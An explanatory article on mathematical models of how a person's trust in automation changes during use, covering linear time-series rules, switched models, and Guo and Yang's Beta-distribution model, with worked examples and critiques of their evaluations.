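# Computational models of dynamic trust and real-time trust estimation

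## Trust, reliance and the tracking problem

Computational models of dynamic trust describe mathematically how a person's trust in a machine rises and falls while they use it. In real-time trust estimation, a program uses such a model during the task to keep updating an estimate of the person's trust, which nobody can measure directly. It bases the estimate on what the machine has just done and how the person has just responded. The machine may be a pump controller, a drone, a self-driving car, a household robot or a chatbot. The subject grew out of human factors research, the study of people who operate technical systems, where Lee and Moray published a time-series model of trust in 1992. Roboticists have since taken it up.

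Researchers want to estimate trust because people sometimes rely on machines when they should not, which human factors researchers call misuse, and sometimes reject them when they should not, which is called disuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from which much of the field takes its definitions, opens with examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefits. A machine with a decent estimate of its user's trust could respond to either problem, for instance by showing more of its evidence or by handing back control.

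### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that a machine will help achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust therefore matters only when the person has something at stake and doesn't know exactly what the machine will do. Reliance is the behavior of accepting the machine's output, delegating to it or letting it run, rather than intervening or overriding it.

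*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) quotes other definitions of trust, as an expectation about another's word, a willingness to be vulnerable, or a state of vulnerability or risk. The choice of definition matters to a modeller. If trust were simply a kind of behaviour, the modeller could read it directly from the log of button presses, but if it is an attitude, the modeller has to estimate it, using the log as evidence.

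Lee and See treat trust as an attitude in a chain they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. A person's knowledge and experience shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour unless something prevents it. Many things can prevent it: an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves because the task is easy by hand. An observer who saw only the manual control would wrongly infer low trust.

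It is just as easy to mistake reliance for trust. A nurse with a full ward may doubt a dosing aid but follow it because she has no time to check it. A person may also give a job to a machine they think is mediocre because they think they would do it worse themselves. Lee and See report experimental support for this second case. Operators with low self-confidence were more inclined to use the automatic controller. They also review a study of a vehicle navigation aid in which the aid's errors lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were sure of their own knowledge, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

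So the same action means different things in different circumstances. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) suggests that an intervention may signal diminished trust when the person can replace the machine or has a light enough workload to supervise it.

### Calibration

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the current situation. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it.

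Suppose an alarm is right 90% of the time, checking it takes one minute, and acting on a false alarm wastes five. A user with calibrated trust expects to lose half a minute per alarm if she acts without checking (10% of five minutes). That is less than the minute a check takes, so she doesn't check, and she loses 50 minutes over 100 alarms. A user who treats the alarm as right only 60% of the time expects to lose two minutes on each unchecked alarm. He therefore checks all 100, which takes 100 minutes, so his undertrust loses him 50 minutes compared with the first user.

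A colleague who never checks, because he assumes that the alarm is always right, acts exactly as the calibrated user does on this job and loses the same 50 minutes. His overtrust shows only when the stakes rise. If acting on a false alarm wastes 30 minutes, the calibrated user expects to lose three minutes per unchecked alarm, starts checking, and spends 100 minutes in all. The colleague still doesn't check and loses 300. This makes it hard to infer trust from behaviour, because two people with different levels of trust acted the same way until false alarms wasted more time.

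The machine's capability also changes. If the same alarm is right only 60% of the time in a storm but more often in calm weather, someone who always treats it as right 60% of the time trusts it the right amount in the storm and too little on a calm day. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely trust follows such moment-to-moment changes. They argue that trust with poor temporal specificity acts as a time delay, which makes the person's reliance unstable.

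### The part of trust that moves

Some of a person's trust hardly changes during a task. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) summarise Hoff and Bashir's scheme, which separates dispositional trust (a general tendency to trust), situational trust (which depends on the setting and the person's condition in it) and learned trust (which comes from knowledge of the particular system). Learned trust has an initial part, present before the first use, and a dynamic part that forms during use. The models track the dynamic part. The other layers mostly enter as a starting value, sometimes crudely. In *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad criticise earlier work for setting everyone's initial trust at 0.5.

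Most researchers have measured trust once, with a questionnaire at the end of the session. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the snapshot view and contrast it with a dynamic one. For example, Ruth and Omar might each spend an hour with the same decision aid. Ruth's trust starts at 30 on a scale of 100 and rises to 60, while Omar's starts at 90 and falls to 60, so their final ratings are identical. If the right level of trust in the aid is 80, Ruth is moving towards it and may need only more practice, but Omar has dropped below it and his trust is still falling. The final questionnaire also comes too late for the aid to respond to his loss of trust during the session.

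Experiments with more frequent trust ratings find that trust changes considerably before the end. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) reports driving-simulator studies in which trust rose during early use, dipped after the car asked the driver to take over or malfunctioned, and then recovered. A single rating taken after the recovery would have missed the dip.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every trial. Their 75 participants looked at a series of pictures and later tried, 40 times, to pick a picture they had seen from a pair. Each time they made a first choice alone, saw the recommendation of an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid on a sliding scale. The differences between consecutive ratings give 39 changes in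 trust per person, or 2,925 in all. A single questionnaire at the end would have given only 75 ratings. Trust fell more after the aid failed than it rose after the aid succeeded. The drop after a failure was larger when the participant's final choice was wrong, and the rise after a success was larger when their first choice had been wrong.

### Why not just keep asking?

A memory test has natural pauses in which people can rate their trust on a slider, but most work with machines is harder to interrupt. Guo and Yang tested their model on data from a simulated surveillance mission in which each participant steered four drones with a joystick and searched the drones' images for threats. The participant could see only one of the two displays at a time. After each of 100 trials, participants rated the drones' reliability, their own trust and their own confidence, giving 300 ratings in about an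 hour. This is tolerable for paid participants in a laboratory, but in a real mission each question would take attention from the drones. Guo and Yang point out that people under high workload or time pressure may be unable to report their trust at all. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) also warns that surveys can be obtrusive, depending on their form and frequency.

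Asking people to rate their trust less often gives less detail about how it changes. In an experiment described by Yang and colleagues, Manzey and colleagues collected five ratings over a session with about 20 successes and one or two failures. The ratings showed that trust fell sharply after the failures, but not how it fell and recovered between ratings.

Guo and Yang compromise on how often users report their trust. A new user rates it after every task in a short training session, and after that only when they choose to. The data also include the robot's full record of successes and failures, and the complete ratings of earlier users who worked with the same robot. The aim is to predict the new user's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, after any given task. Other researchers use behaviour or bodily signals instead of the occasional reports.

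### The estimation loop

Nearly all these methods share one structure, which a household example from Guo and Yang illustrates. A robot reminds an older person of a medical check-up. The person goes to the surgery without looking at the calendar and finds that the doctor has moved the appointment. The robot's performance, here a failure, is the input. The person's trust falls, but trust is a hidden state that no sensor can measure directly. The output is behaviour, such as looking at the calendar before acting on the next reminder, and perhaps signals such as gaze or heart rate. An estimator uses the failure and the look at the calendar to form a belief, which in this field means a probability distribution over the person's current trust. The robot may then act on that belief, for example by showing with each reminder when it last updated the calendar. The person sees this, and the cycle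 repeats.

This loop contains a smaller one between trust and reliance, which runs even when nobody is estimating trust. Lee and See observe that people mostly learn what a machine can do by relying on it. Two operators who differ slightly in initial trust can therefore end up trusting the machine to very different degrees. One engages the automation, sees it work and trusts it more, while the other stays on manual control and learns nothing new. This effect depends on the type of machine. A person can watch a system that highlights possible targets without relying on it, but can judge an automatic pump controller only while it controls the pump. People also monitor a highly trusted machine less often, so they may miss a fault. Trust changes in response to what the person experienced, which the machine's log records imperfectly.

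### The notation

$T_k$ is the person's trust after the $k$-th event, $e_k$ is the event itself (such as a success or a failure), and $o_k$ is what the estimator observes of the person afterwards. To keep the calculation manageable, most models make the Markov assumption that, given the present state and the new event, the earlier past adds no information about what comes next.

$$P(T_k \mid T_0, \dots, T_{k-1}, e_1, \dots, e_k) = P(T_k \mid T_{k-1}, e_k)$$

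If the state is only a trust level and one rule holds for everybody, the next failure must affect Ruth and Omar in the same way, because both are at 60. Lee and See cite evidence that gives reason to doubt this. Initial experience has a lasting effect, and trust holds up better when a machine's reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and improves. Modellers can account for such differences by fitting a separate rule to each person or by including more in the state than a single level. Guo and Yang do both. Their model keeps two running totals, one that grows with successes and one that grows with failures, so two people at the same level can still differ in how far the next event moves them.

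The right-hand side of the equation above is the transition model, the rule that says how trust changes after an event:

$$P(T_k \mid T_{k-1}, e_k)$$

With only two levels of trust, high and low, it might give a person at high trust a 30% chance of dropping to low after a failed reminder. The observation model says how likely each visible behaviour or signal is at each level of trust:

$$P(o_k \mid T_k)$$

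It might put the chance that the person checks the calendar at 20% when trust is high and 70% when it is low. Bayes' rule turns this around, from the probability of the behaviour given the trust to the probability of the trust given the behaviour:

$$P(T_k \mid o_k) = \frac{P(o_k \mid T_k)\,P(T_k)}{P(o_k)}$$

Here $P(T_k)$ is the belief before the observation, after the transition model has accounted for the latest event, and $P(o_k)$ scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. With the numbers above, a calendar check is 3.5 times as likely under low trust as under high trust, so seeing one multiplies the odds of low trust by 3.5. Filtering means repeating these two steps, first updating for the event and then for the observation, using only the data received so far.

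The observation model also has to account for the gap between trust and reliance. If the person is late and has no time to check the calendar, not checking is equally likely at both levels of trust, so the likelihood ratio is one and the belief should not change. An estimator whose observation model leaves out the hurry will treat the missing check as a sign of high trust.

Guo and Yang instead use Bayes' rule to infer the parameters that govern how a particular person's trust changes, such as how much a failure affects it. Their model updates those parameters only when the person gives a new trust report. Between reports, the predicted trust changes only with the robot's successes and failures, so the person's behaviour cannot correct it. Researchers usually score estimators against people's own trust reports, whether or not the estimators use behaviour, but they disagree about how far those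 reports should be treated as the truth.

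## Equations that update trust from performance

If a machine's successes and failures change a person's trust, a transition model needs a rule for how much each one changes it. The simplest rules give the next level of trust as a single number rather than a probability distribution. Researchers call models with such rules deterministic, although several add a random term for whatever the rule leaves out.

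### The pasteurization plant

Yang and colleagues describe the experiment on which Lee and Moray based their 1992 model, which used a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. Each participant ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each one by hand or leave it to the automation. Over three days, each person did 10 practice trials and then 50 experimental ones, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each. On trials 26 and 40, a pump did not respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

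Lee and Moray first used a linear regression that predicted trust from the current trial alone. Its inputs were the plant's performance (its output divided by its input) and the fault. As *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* points out, this regression ignored everything that had happened before. Their time-series model brings in the previous trial:

$$T_k = \varphi_1 T_{k-1} + A_1 P_k + A_1\varphi_2 P_{k-1} + A_2 F_k + A_2\varphi_3 F_{k-1} + \varepsilon_k$$

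Here $P_k$ is the plant's performance on trial $k$ (not a probability), $F_k$ is the fault, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. The coefficient $\varphi_1$ is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the weights of performance and faults, and $\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_3$ set how much the previous trial's performance and fault directly affect current trust.

If $\varphi_1$ is 0.5, $A_2$ is −2 and $\varphi_3$ is 0.3, a fault of size 1 lowers trust by 2 points on the trial where it happens. On the next trial, trust is still 1.6 points lower than it would have been without the fault, because 1 point carries over from the lower trust and 0.6 comes directly from the previous trial's fault. After that, the loss halves each trial, to 0.8 and then 0.4. Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis on the same kind of plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to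 automation*, also reports that the effects of faults spread over several trials.

Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, report that Lee and Moray tried adding terms from two or three trials back, which did not improve the fit. An older fault affects trust in this model only through the previous trial's trust, which it has already lowered. Lee's thesis also describes a related time-series model that uses trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each operator to predict how much operators use the three automatic controllers. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance. Those figures are for reliance, so they don't show how well performance and faults predict trust.

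The 2023 review criticizes the model for not explaining why trust should be a weighted sum of these particular terms. It also notes that the equation applies only where performance and faults are defined in the same way and can be recorded. Raeth and Reising faced this problem when they adapted the model for fighter pilots. They replaced Lee and Moray's four fault sizes with a continuous scale, averaged over a longer history and added a term for danger. They based these changes on the human factors literature because they had no combat data to fit.

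### A first-order rule

Without the separate fault terms and the direct effect of the previous trial's performance, Lee and Moray's equation reduces to a first-order linear rule, which looks back only to the latest value of trust:

$$T_{k+1} = aT_k + bP_k + c$$

The carry-over $a$ lies between 0 and 1, $b$ is the effect of performance and $c$ is a constant. If performance stays at $P$, trust settles at $(bP + c)/(1-a)$.

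For example, let trust run from 0 to 100, count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and set $a$ to 0.9, $b$ to 8 and $c$ to 0. With unbroken successes trust settles at 80. One failure takes it to 72. The next success brings it to 72.8, the one after that to 73.5, and so on, because each step removes a tenth of the remaining gap. After $n$ successes the gap is $8 \times 0.9^n$, which halves in

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.9} \approx 6.6 \text{ steps}$$

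After seven successes, trust is back to about 76. If $a$ were 0.5, the gap would halve at every step. The time these changes take depends on the length of a step, so 6.6 steps could take a few seconds in a model that updates every second or most of a workday in one that updates after each task.

### Trust against self-confidence

Reliance also depends on operators' confidence in their own manual control. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) includes this confidence in a model that predicts both trust and reliance. The model extends decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person's preference between two options builds up gradually until it crosses a threshold.

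In their model the operator keeps an estimate $E_k$ of what the automation can do. While the operator can see the automation's true capability $C$, the estimate moves towards it. While the operator cannot, the estimate drifts back to its initial value $E_0$:

$$E_k = E_{k-1} + \tfrac{1}{b_1}(C_{k-1} - E_{k-1}) \quad \text{or} \quad E_k = E_{k-1} + \tfrac{1}{b_0}(E_0 - E_{k-1})$$

A perfectly clear interface has $b_1 = 1$, and a murkier one has a larger value. Trust then follows the estimate with some inertia:

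$$T_k = (1-s)\,T_{k-1} + s\,E_k + \varepsilon_k$$

This is a first-order rule with a carry-over of $1-s$. Self-confidence follows the same rule, but is updated from the operator's estimate of their own manual skill. An operator on automatic control switches to manual when trust falls below self-confidence by more than a threshold $\theta$, and switches back only when trust exceeds self-confidence by more than $\theta$.

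In a noise-free example, an operator starts with trust of 0.8 and a fixed self-confidence of 0.5. The parameters $b_1 = 2$, $s = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.27$ are values that Gao and Lee used. The automation fails completely, so its capability drops from 0.8 to 0. Over the next four steps, trust falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15. It is below self-confidence by the second step, but the operator doesn't take over until the fourth, when the difference exceeds 0.27.

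If the automation recovers at that moment and the operator can watch it while working manually, trust climbs back and the operator returns to automatic control after seven steps. If the operator can judge the automation only by using it, the estimate drifts towards its initial value. With $b_0$ at 50, a value that Gao and Lee tried, the return takes about 160 steps. Gao and Lee's own simulations show the same contrast, which they suggest may explain why trust in a pump controller failed to recover fully in Lee and Moray's experiment, while participants in other studies went back to recovered automation without delay.

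Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who ran another simulated juice plant. Some participants heard a continuous sound that tracked the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. Faults affected either the automatic control first or the manual control first. Across the four conditions, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time between the two kinds of control. Its predictions of trust had correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 with participants' ratings. However, Gao and Lee fitted some of the parameters to these same data, so the figures don't measure how well the model would predict results for a new group.

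The tests support inertia in reliance better than inertia in trust. When Gao and Lee set the threshold to zero in one condition, the fit fell from 79% to 6%. The simulated operators kept switching within a trial, while real ones spent almost all or almost none of each trial on automatic control. But when Gao and Lee removed the inertia of trust by setting $s$ to 1, the fit fell only to 77%, because the operator's estimate still lagged behind the automation's true capability and this produced much the same delay.

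### Three regularities

Yang and colleagues list three regularities in the way trust changes, which they call continuity, negativity bias and stabilization. Continuity means that trust at one moment depends on trust just before. Lee and Moray's carry-over term is evidence for it, and so are the small changes in Yang and colleagues' own picture-memory experiment. On a scale of 100, a single recommendation moved trust by an average of between one and five points:

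| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The table also shows the negativity bias: failures usually move trust more than successes do. When participants were right both times, trust fell 3.7 points after a wrong recommendation and rose 1.2 points after a right one. When they were wrong both times, it fell 4.2 points and rose 1.6. Earlier experiments had only one or two failures among 20 to 50 trials, so their participants may have reacted strongly because failures were rare. Yang and colleagues found the bias even though the least reliable aid was wrong on 12 of 40 trials. But people varied a great deal. The standard deviations of the drops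 were 4.2 to 4.6 points, about as large as the drops themselves.

Some asymmetry would appear even if people had no such bias. Once trust has settled, its rises and falls must cancel out, so if an aid is right 80% of the time, the average fall must be four times the average rise. If this were the only cause of the asymmetry, the ratio would grow from 2.3 for an aid that is right 70% of the time to 9 for one that is right 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes, which suggests that canceling out does not fully explain the asymmetry.

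Trust rose by 1.9 points when a correct recommendation corrected a participant's mistake and by 1.2 points when it only confirmed the participant's choice, a statistically significant difference. An equation whose only input is the machine's record would predict the same gain in both cases.

Stabilization means that an average person's trust settles after repeated use of the same machine. Yang and colleagues take this from other work by their group, and their memory experiment is too short to test it. For example, suppose a participant who always chooses correctly gains 1.2 points of trust per success and loses 3.7 per failure, whatever their current trust. Their trust would hold steady only if the aid were right about 76% of the time. With a more reliable aid it would eventually rise to the top of the scale, and with a less reliable one it would fall to the bottom. But with an aid that is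 right 70% of the time, it would fall by only about 11 points over 40 trials. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, note that studies assuming convergence typically last only hours or days. They argue that on a long mission, such as one into deep space, small disturbances might lead to quite different final levels of trust.

The first-order rule only partly reproduces stabilization. If the machine in the earlier example succeeds at random 90% of the time, average trust settles at 72. But individual values keep fluctuating around that average with a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, and the thousandth failure lowers trust as much as the tenth. Guo and Yang's Beta model avoids this because each new event has less effect as experience accumulates.

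### Why one linear rule cannot be asymmetric

Another problem with a single linear rule is that it can reproduce the negativity bias at one level of trust but then gets it wrong at others. If a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, and $a$ is 0.9, $b$ is 2.45 and $c$ is 5.75, a person at 70 gains 1.2 points from a success and loses 3.7 from a failure, exactly as in Yang and colleagues' data. But the same rule gives a person at 45 a gain of 3.7 and a loss of 1.2. The term $bP$ is the same size in both directions, so all the asymmetry comes from the pull towards a middle value, which makes gains larger than losses when trust is below that value.

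When there are only two outcomes, a modeller can get around this by coding a failure as −3 and a success as +1. Lee and Moray's separate weight for faults works in a similar way. Both methods are harder to apply when performance is a continuous quantity, such as the rate at which robots find people, because there may be no single event to label as a fault. With a single carry-over, trust also recovers from a drop at the same speed as it fades after a rise, so the rule cannot describe someone who loses trust quickly and regains it slowly.

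### A rule that switches

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, use one linear rule to update trust when the machine does worse than expected and another when it does as well or better. They tested this switched linear model in a simulated search for 30 survivors in a 50-by-50-kilometre square. A ring of robots with limited fuel swept the area while a human supervisor set the ring's radius, from 1 to 10 kilometres. Widening the ring covered the ground faster but made detection less reliable. The supervisors also did two-digit subtractions at the same time.

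The model's input is the rate at which the robots have found survivors recently, minus a benchmark representing the supervisor's expectations. The benchmark is half the average rate since the start, so robots that find survivors at a steady pace always count as doing better than expected. If the robots have found 40% of the survivors in 400 seconds, the benchmark is 0.05 percentage points per second. The input is then +0.05 if they found a quarter of those survivors in the last 100 seconds, and −0.05 if they found none.

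In each mode $m$ the model is a first-order rule with its own coefficients:

$$T_{k+1} = A_m T_k + B_m P_k + G_m$$

The model has six modes because it divides performance into two ranges (below expectation or not) and trust into three. It mostly uses two of them, one for each performance range, which apply when trust is between 0.1% and 99.9%. The other four apply at the ends of the trust scale, where they push trust back towards the middle and weaken the effect of performance to keep the prediction between 0% and 100%.

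Williams and colleagues also wanted a model that could run without a constant stream of data. They used event-triggered sampling, which records a new value only when it differs enough from the last one, to log the share of survivors found and the supervisor's changes to the radius. The supervisors reported trust only as an increase, a decrease or no change. The starting trust value came from a 14-question trust scale, and each reported increase or decrease moved it by 5 percentage points. If a supervisor went 45 seconds without making a report, the simulation paused until they made one.

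The 51 participants each did a one-minute practice and two full sessions. Williams and colleagues fitted the models to the first full session and tested them on the second. For every participant, a version that used the previous two trust values instead of one predicted almost the same course of trust, which agrees with Lee and Moray's finding that a longer memory adds little. Most of the fitted carry-over values were close to 1, probably in part because recorded trust stays constant between button presses and so nearly always equals its previous value.

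### Three clusters of supervisors

Williams and colleagues then used a standard clustering algorithm to group people by their carry-over below expectation and their carry-over above it. They chose three clusters because a larger number left some people in a cluster of their own. In each pair of figures in the table, the first applies when the robots do worse than expected and the second when they do as well or better. The half-lives are approximate because they are calculated from rounded carry-over values. A step appears to last one second.

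| Cluster | Share of people | Carry-over $A$ | Half-life in steps | Effect of performance $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.998 / 0.997 | 350 / 230 | 24.2 / 8.88 |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 0.988 / 0.997 | 57 / 230 | −2.72 / −4.78 |
| Optimistic | about 8% | 0.996 / 0.971 | 170 / 24 | 202 / 114 |

No whole number of people out of 51 makes 59.2%, but 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49 give all three percentages. Two participants therefore seem to be missing from the clusters, and the optimistic cluster contains four people.

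The clusters are named only for how fast trust moves in each mode. In the pessimistic cluster, trust moves faster when the robots do badly, and Williams and colleagues describe it as quick to lose and slow to gain. In the optimistic cluster, it moves faster when the robots do well. In the ambivalent cluster, trust moves at about the same speed in both modes, but it responds almost three times as strongly to each unit of performance below expectation as to each unit above it. Williams and colleagues take this as a reason to use a switched model for that group too.

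Taken literally, the pessimistic cluster's negative performance coefficients mean that better performance lowers trust. With the performance term close to zero, the fitted rule for bad spells moves trust towards about 78%, so a supervisor at 90% loses trust in a bad spell but one at 60% gains it. Williams and colleagues do not discuss the negative sign. One possible explanation is that these people's trust hardly followed the survivor count, so the fitted coefficients were small and could have come out with either sign. An estimator that used these coefficients would respond to the robots' performance in the wrong direction for about a third of the people in the study.

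Williams and colleagues compared three kinds of model on the second session: one fitted to each person, one to each cluster and one to the whole population. They judged each kind by its largest mean squared error between predicted and reported trust for any one person. The population model did worst, and two of the three cluster models, the pessimistic and optimistic ones, did better than the individual models. They attribute this to overfitting, since a model fitted closely to one person's first session predicted poorly when that person's trust behaved differently in the second, while a cluster model drew on more varied data.

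A maximum error depends entirely on the worst-predicted person, so it doesn't show which model is best for a typical user. It also tends to be lower for small groups. Each cluster's figure appears to cover only its own members. If so, the optimistic model's maximum was taken over just four people and the population model's over about 50. A fairer test would compare the average errors of the cluster and individual models on the same people. It would also have to assign newcomers to a cluster from little data, whereas Williams and colleagues used a full session of trust reports to place each participant.

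## Trust as a Beta distribution

Guo and Yang designed their Beta model for a newcomer who has given only about ten trust reports. In the model, events have less influence as experience accumulates.

### Two running totals

A Beta distribution is a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, and two positive parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set its shape. If $\alpha$ is much larger than $\beta$, most of the probability lies near 1, and the larger their sum, the narrower the distribution. Guo and Yang chose it partly because trust ratings are also bounded. A linear rule, by contrast, can predict a trust of 1.1, which the modeller then has to cut back to 1.

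In their model, $\alpha$ is the person's accumulated good experience with the machine and $\beta$ is the accumulated bad experience. Trust after task $k$ follows the distribution, and its mean serves as the prediction:

$$T_k \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_k, \beta_k), \qquad \hat{T}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_k + \beta_k}$$

A success adds a fixed amount $w_s$ to $\alpha$, and a failure adds a fixed amount $w_f$ to $\beta$. The starting values $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ represent the person's trust before the first task.

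Suppose a person starts with $\alpha_0 = 60$ and $\beta_0 = 40$, with weights $w_s = 20$ and $w_f = 50$. Predicted trust starts at 0.60. One success would raise it to 80/120, or 0.67, and one failure would lower it to 60/150, or 0.40. After 90 successes and 10 failures, $\alpha$ is 1,860 and $\beta$ is 540, so predicted trust is 0.775. Another failure would lower it to about 0.759, a drop of about 0.016, compared with 0.20 for a failure on the first task.

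The reason is that each update depends on $D$, the sum of the two totals. A success closes a fraction $w_s/(D + w_s)$ of the gap between trust and 1, and a failure removes a fraction $w_f/(D + w_f)$ of the current trust. Both fractions shrink as $D$ grows, from a sixth and a third at the start of the example to about 0.8% and 2% after 100 tasks. The model is in effect a first-order rule whose carry-over approaches 1 as experience builds up.

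The model therefore reproduces continuity and stabilization automatically, but it reproduces the negativity bias only when trust is high enough. At the start of the example, a failure moves trust more than a success does only if trust is above one third. Below that, a success moves trust more, much as it did below the middle value in the linear rule.

If both weights were 1, the model would be the standard Bayesian estimate of a success rate, with $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ acting as counts of imaginary past successes and failures. Because the weights can differ, Guo and Yang's model can describe someone who learns from the machine's record but counts each failure more heavily than each success.

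Multiplying all four parameters by the same number changes the width of the distribution but none of the predictions. Starting totals of 6 and 4 with weights of 2 and 5 give the same predictions as before, but the starting standard deviation is 0.15 instead of 0.05. The width represents how much a person's ratings scatter around the predicted value.

### Where trust settles

If the machine succeeds with a constant probability $r$, then after a large number $n$ of tasks it has succeeded about $rn$ times and failed about $(1-r)n$ times. Predicted trust is then

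$$\hat{T}_n \approx \frac{\alpha_0 + r n w_s}{\alpha_0 + \beta_0 + r n w_s + (1-r) n w_f}$$

As $n$ grows, the starting totals become negligible next to the other terms, and $n$ cancels:

$$\hat{T}_\infty = \frac{r w_s}{r w_s + (1-r) w_f}$$

With the weights from the example and a reliability of 0.9, this is 18/(18 + 5), or 0.78. The person has seen the machine work nine times out of ten for as long as anyone likes, and their trust still settles well below 0.9. Rearranging the formula into odds shows why:

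$$\frac{\hat{T}_\infty}{1-\hat{T}_\infty} = \frac{w_s}{w_f} \cdot \frac{r}{1-r}$$

A reliability of 0.9 means the odds of success are 9 to 1. Each failure counts 2.5 times as much as a success, which cuts the odds to 3.6 to 1. Settled trust equals reliability only when successes and failures have equal weight, or when the machine always succeeds or always fails.

This does not prove that the person undertrusts the machine, because trust ratings and reliability may not share a scale. Someone who puts a trust slider at 78 is not necessarily claiming that the machine works 78% of the time. But the formula does predict how settled trust should vary with reliability. The picture-memory experiment by Yang and colleagues allows a rough check of that prediction, since they recorded average trust after the last of the 40 trials.

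| Reliability of the aid | Settled trust if a failure weighs 2.5 times a success | Settled trust if it weighs 1.7 times | Mean reported trust after 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

A single ratio of 1.7 matches all three averages to within four points. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the ratio comes from those same averages and trust may still have been changing after 40 trials. People also varied widely around the averages, with a standard deviation in final trust of almost 26 points for the 70% aid.

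### Learning four numbers about a stranger

Predicting a newcomer's trust requires that person's $\alpha_0$, $\beta_0$, $w_s$ and $w_f$. Guo and Yang start with earlier users who rated their trust after every task. For each of these users, they find the four values that make the recorded ratings most probable, given the robot's successes and failures. The distribution of these values across the earlier users becomes the prior, which gives the probability of each value before the newcomer has reported anything. Because they had few users, Guo and Yang assumed that the four parameters vary independently.

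The newcomer's own reports then adjust the estimate. The program picks the set of parameters, $\theta$, that best combines the two sources of information, a method known as maximum a posteriori estimation:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \left[ \sum_{k \in \text{reports}} \log \text{Beta}(T_k; \alpha_k, \beta_k) + \log P(\theta) \right]$$

The sum rewards parameters that fit the newcomer's reports, and the last term penalizes parameters that were rare among earlier users.

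For example, the model predicts that trust will fall from 0.60 to 0.40 after a failure, but the newcomer reports 0.50. One explanation is that failures matter less to this person, with $w_f$ at 20 instead of 50. Another is that $w_f$ is 50 but the person started with firmer expectations, with starting totals of 150 and 100. Both explanations fit this report, so the program gives more weight to whichever was more common among earlier users. Later reports can distinguish them, because a person with firm expectations will also respond weakly to early successes.

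Among the people Guo and Yang studied, $\alpha_0$ was larger than $\beta_0$ on average, so most began with a favourable view of the drones. For most of them, $w_f$ was larger than $w_s$.

### The test on 39 people

Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from the four-drone surveillance mission, using the 39 participants whose drones gave yes-or-no alerts. The drones were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Guo and Yang treated each participant in turn as the newcomer and estimated the prior from the other 38. They gave the model the newcomer's trust ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, 18 of the 100 ratings in all, and used it to predict the ratings on trials 11 to 100.

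Guo and Yang's model had an average RMSE of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its predictions were typically off by about seven points out of 100. A time-series model of Lee and Moray's type had an error of 0.101. OPTIMo, a 2015 model by Xu and Dudek that infers trust partly from what the user does, had an error of 0.139. Both differences were statistically significant. Guo and Yang attribute their model's advantage mainly to the diminishing effect of each new event, since most participants' trust varied at the start of the session and then settled.

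The comparison puts OPTIMo at a disadvantage. To give the three models the same information, Guo and Yang supplied the robot's performance history and removed other behavioural data, such as the user's interventions. OPTIMo depends on those data to correct its estimate, so its score here is weak evidence of how well the full model performs.

The error of 0.072 also depends on the continuing reports. It rose to 0.085 when the gap between reports was 25 trials instead of ten, and fell to 0.064 with a gap of five and 0.059 with a gap of two. A designer can use these figures to decide how often to interrupt the user, but they do not show how well the model would perform with no reports after training.

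The length of training mattered less. With a report every ten trials after training, the error was 0.076 for 5 training trials, 0.072 for 10, 0.071 for 20 and 0.068 for 40. This small improvement may be partly an artefact. The test starts when training ends, so longer training excludes more of the early trials from the test, and those are the trials in which trust changes most and is hardest to predict.

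Guo and Yang did not test a model that simply repeats the person's last report, which could be a strong competitor. In the picture-memory experiment, average changes in trust ranged from one to five points per trial. With a gap of two, the last report is never more than two trials old, yet the Beta model was off by about six points. If ratings in the drone mission changed as slowly as those in the memory experiment, repeating the last report would probably have been more accurate. The outcome is harder to predict with a gap of ten trials.

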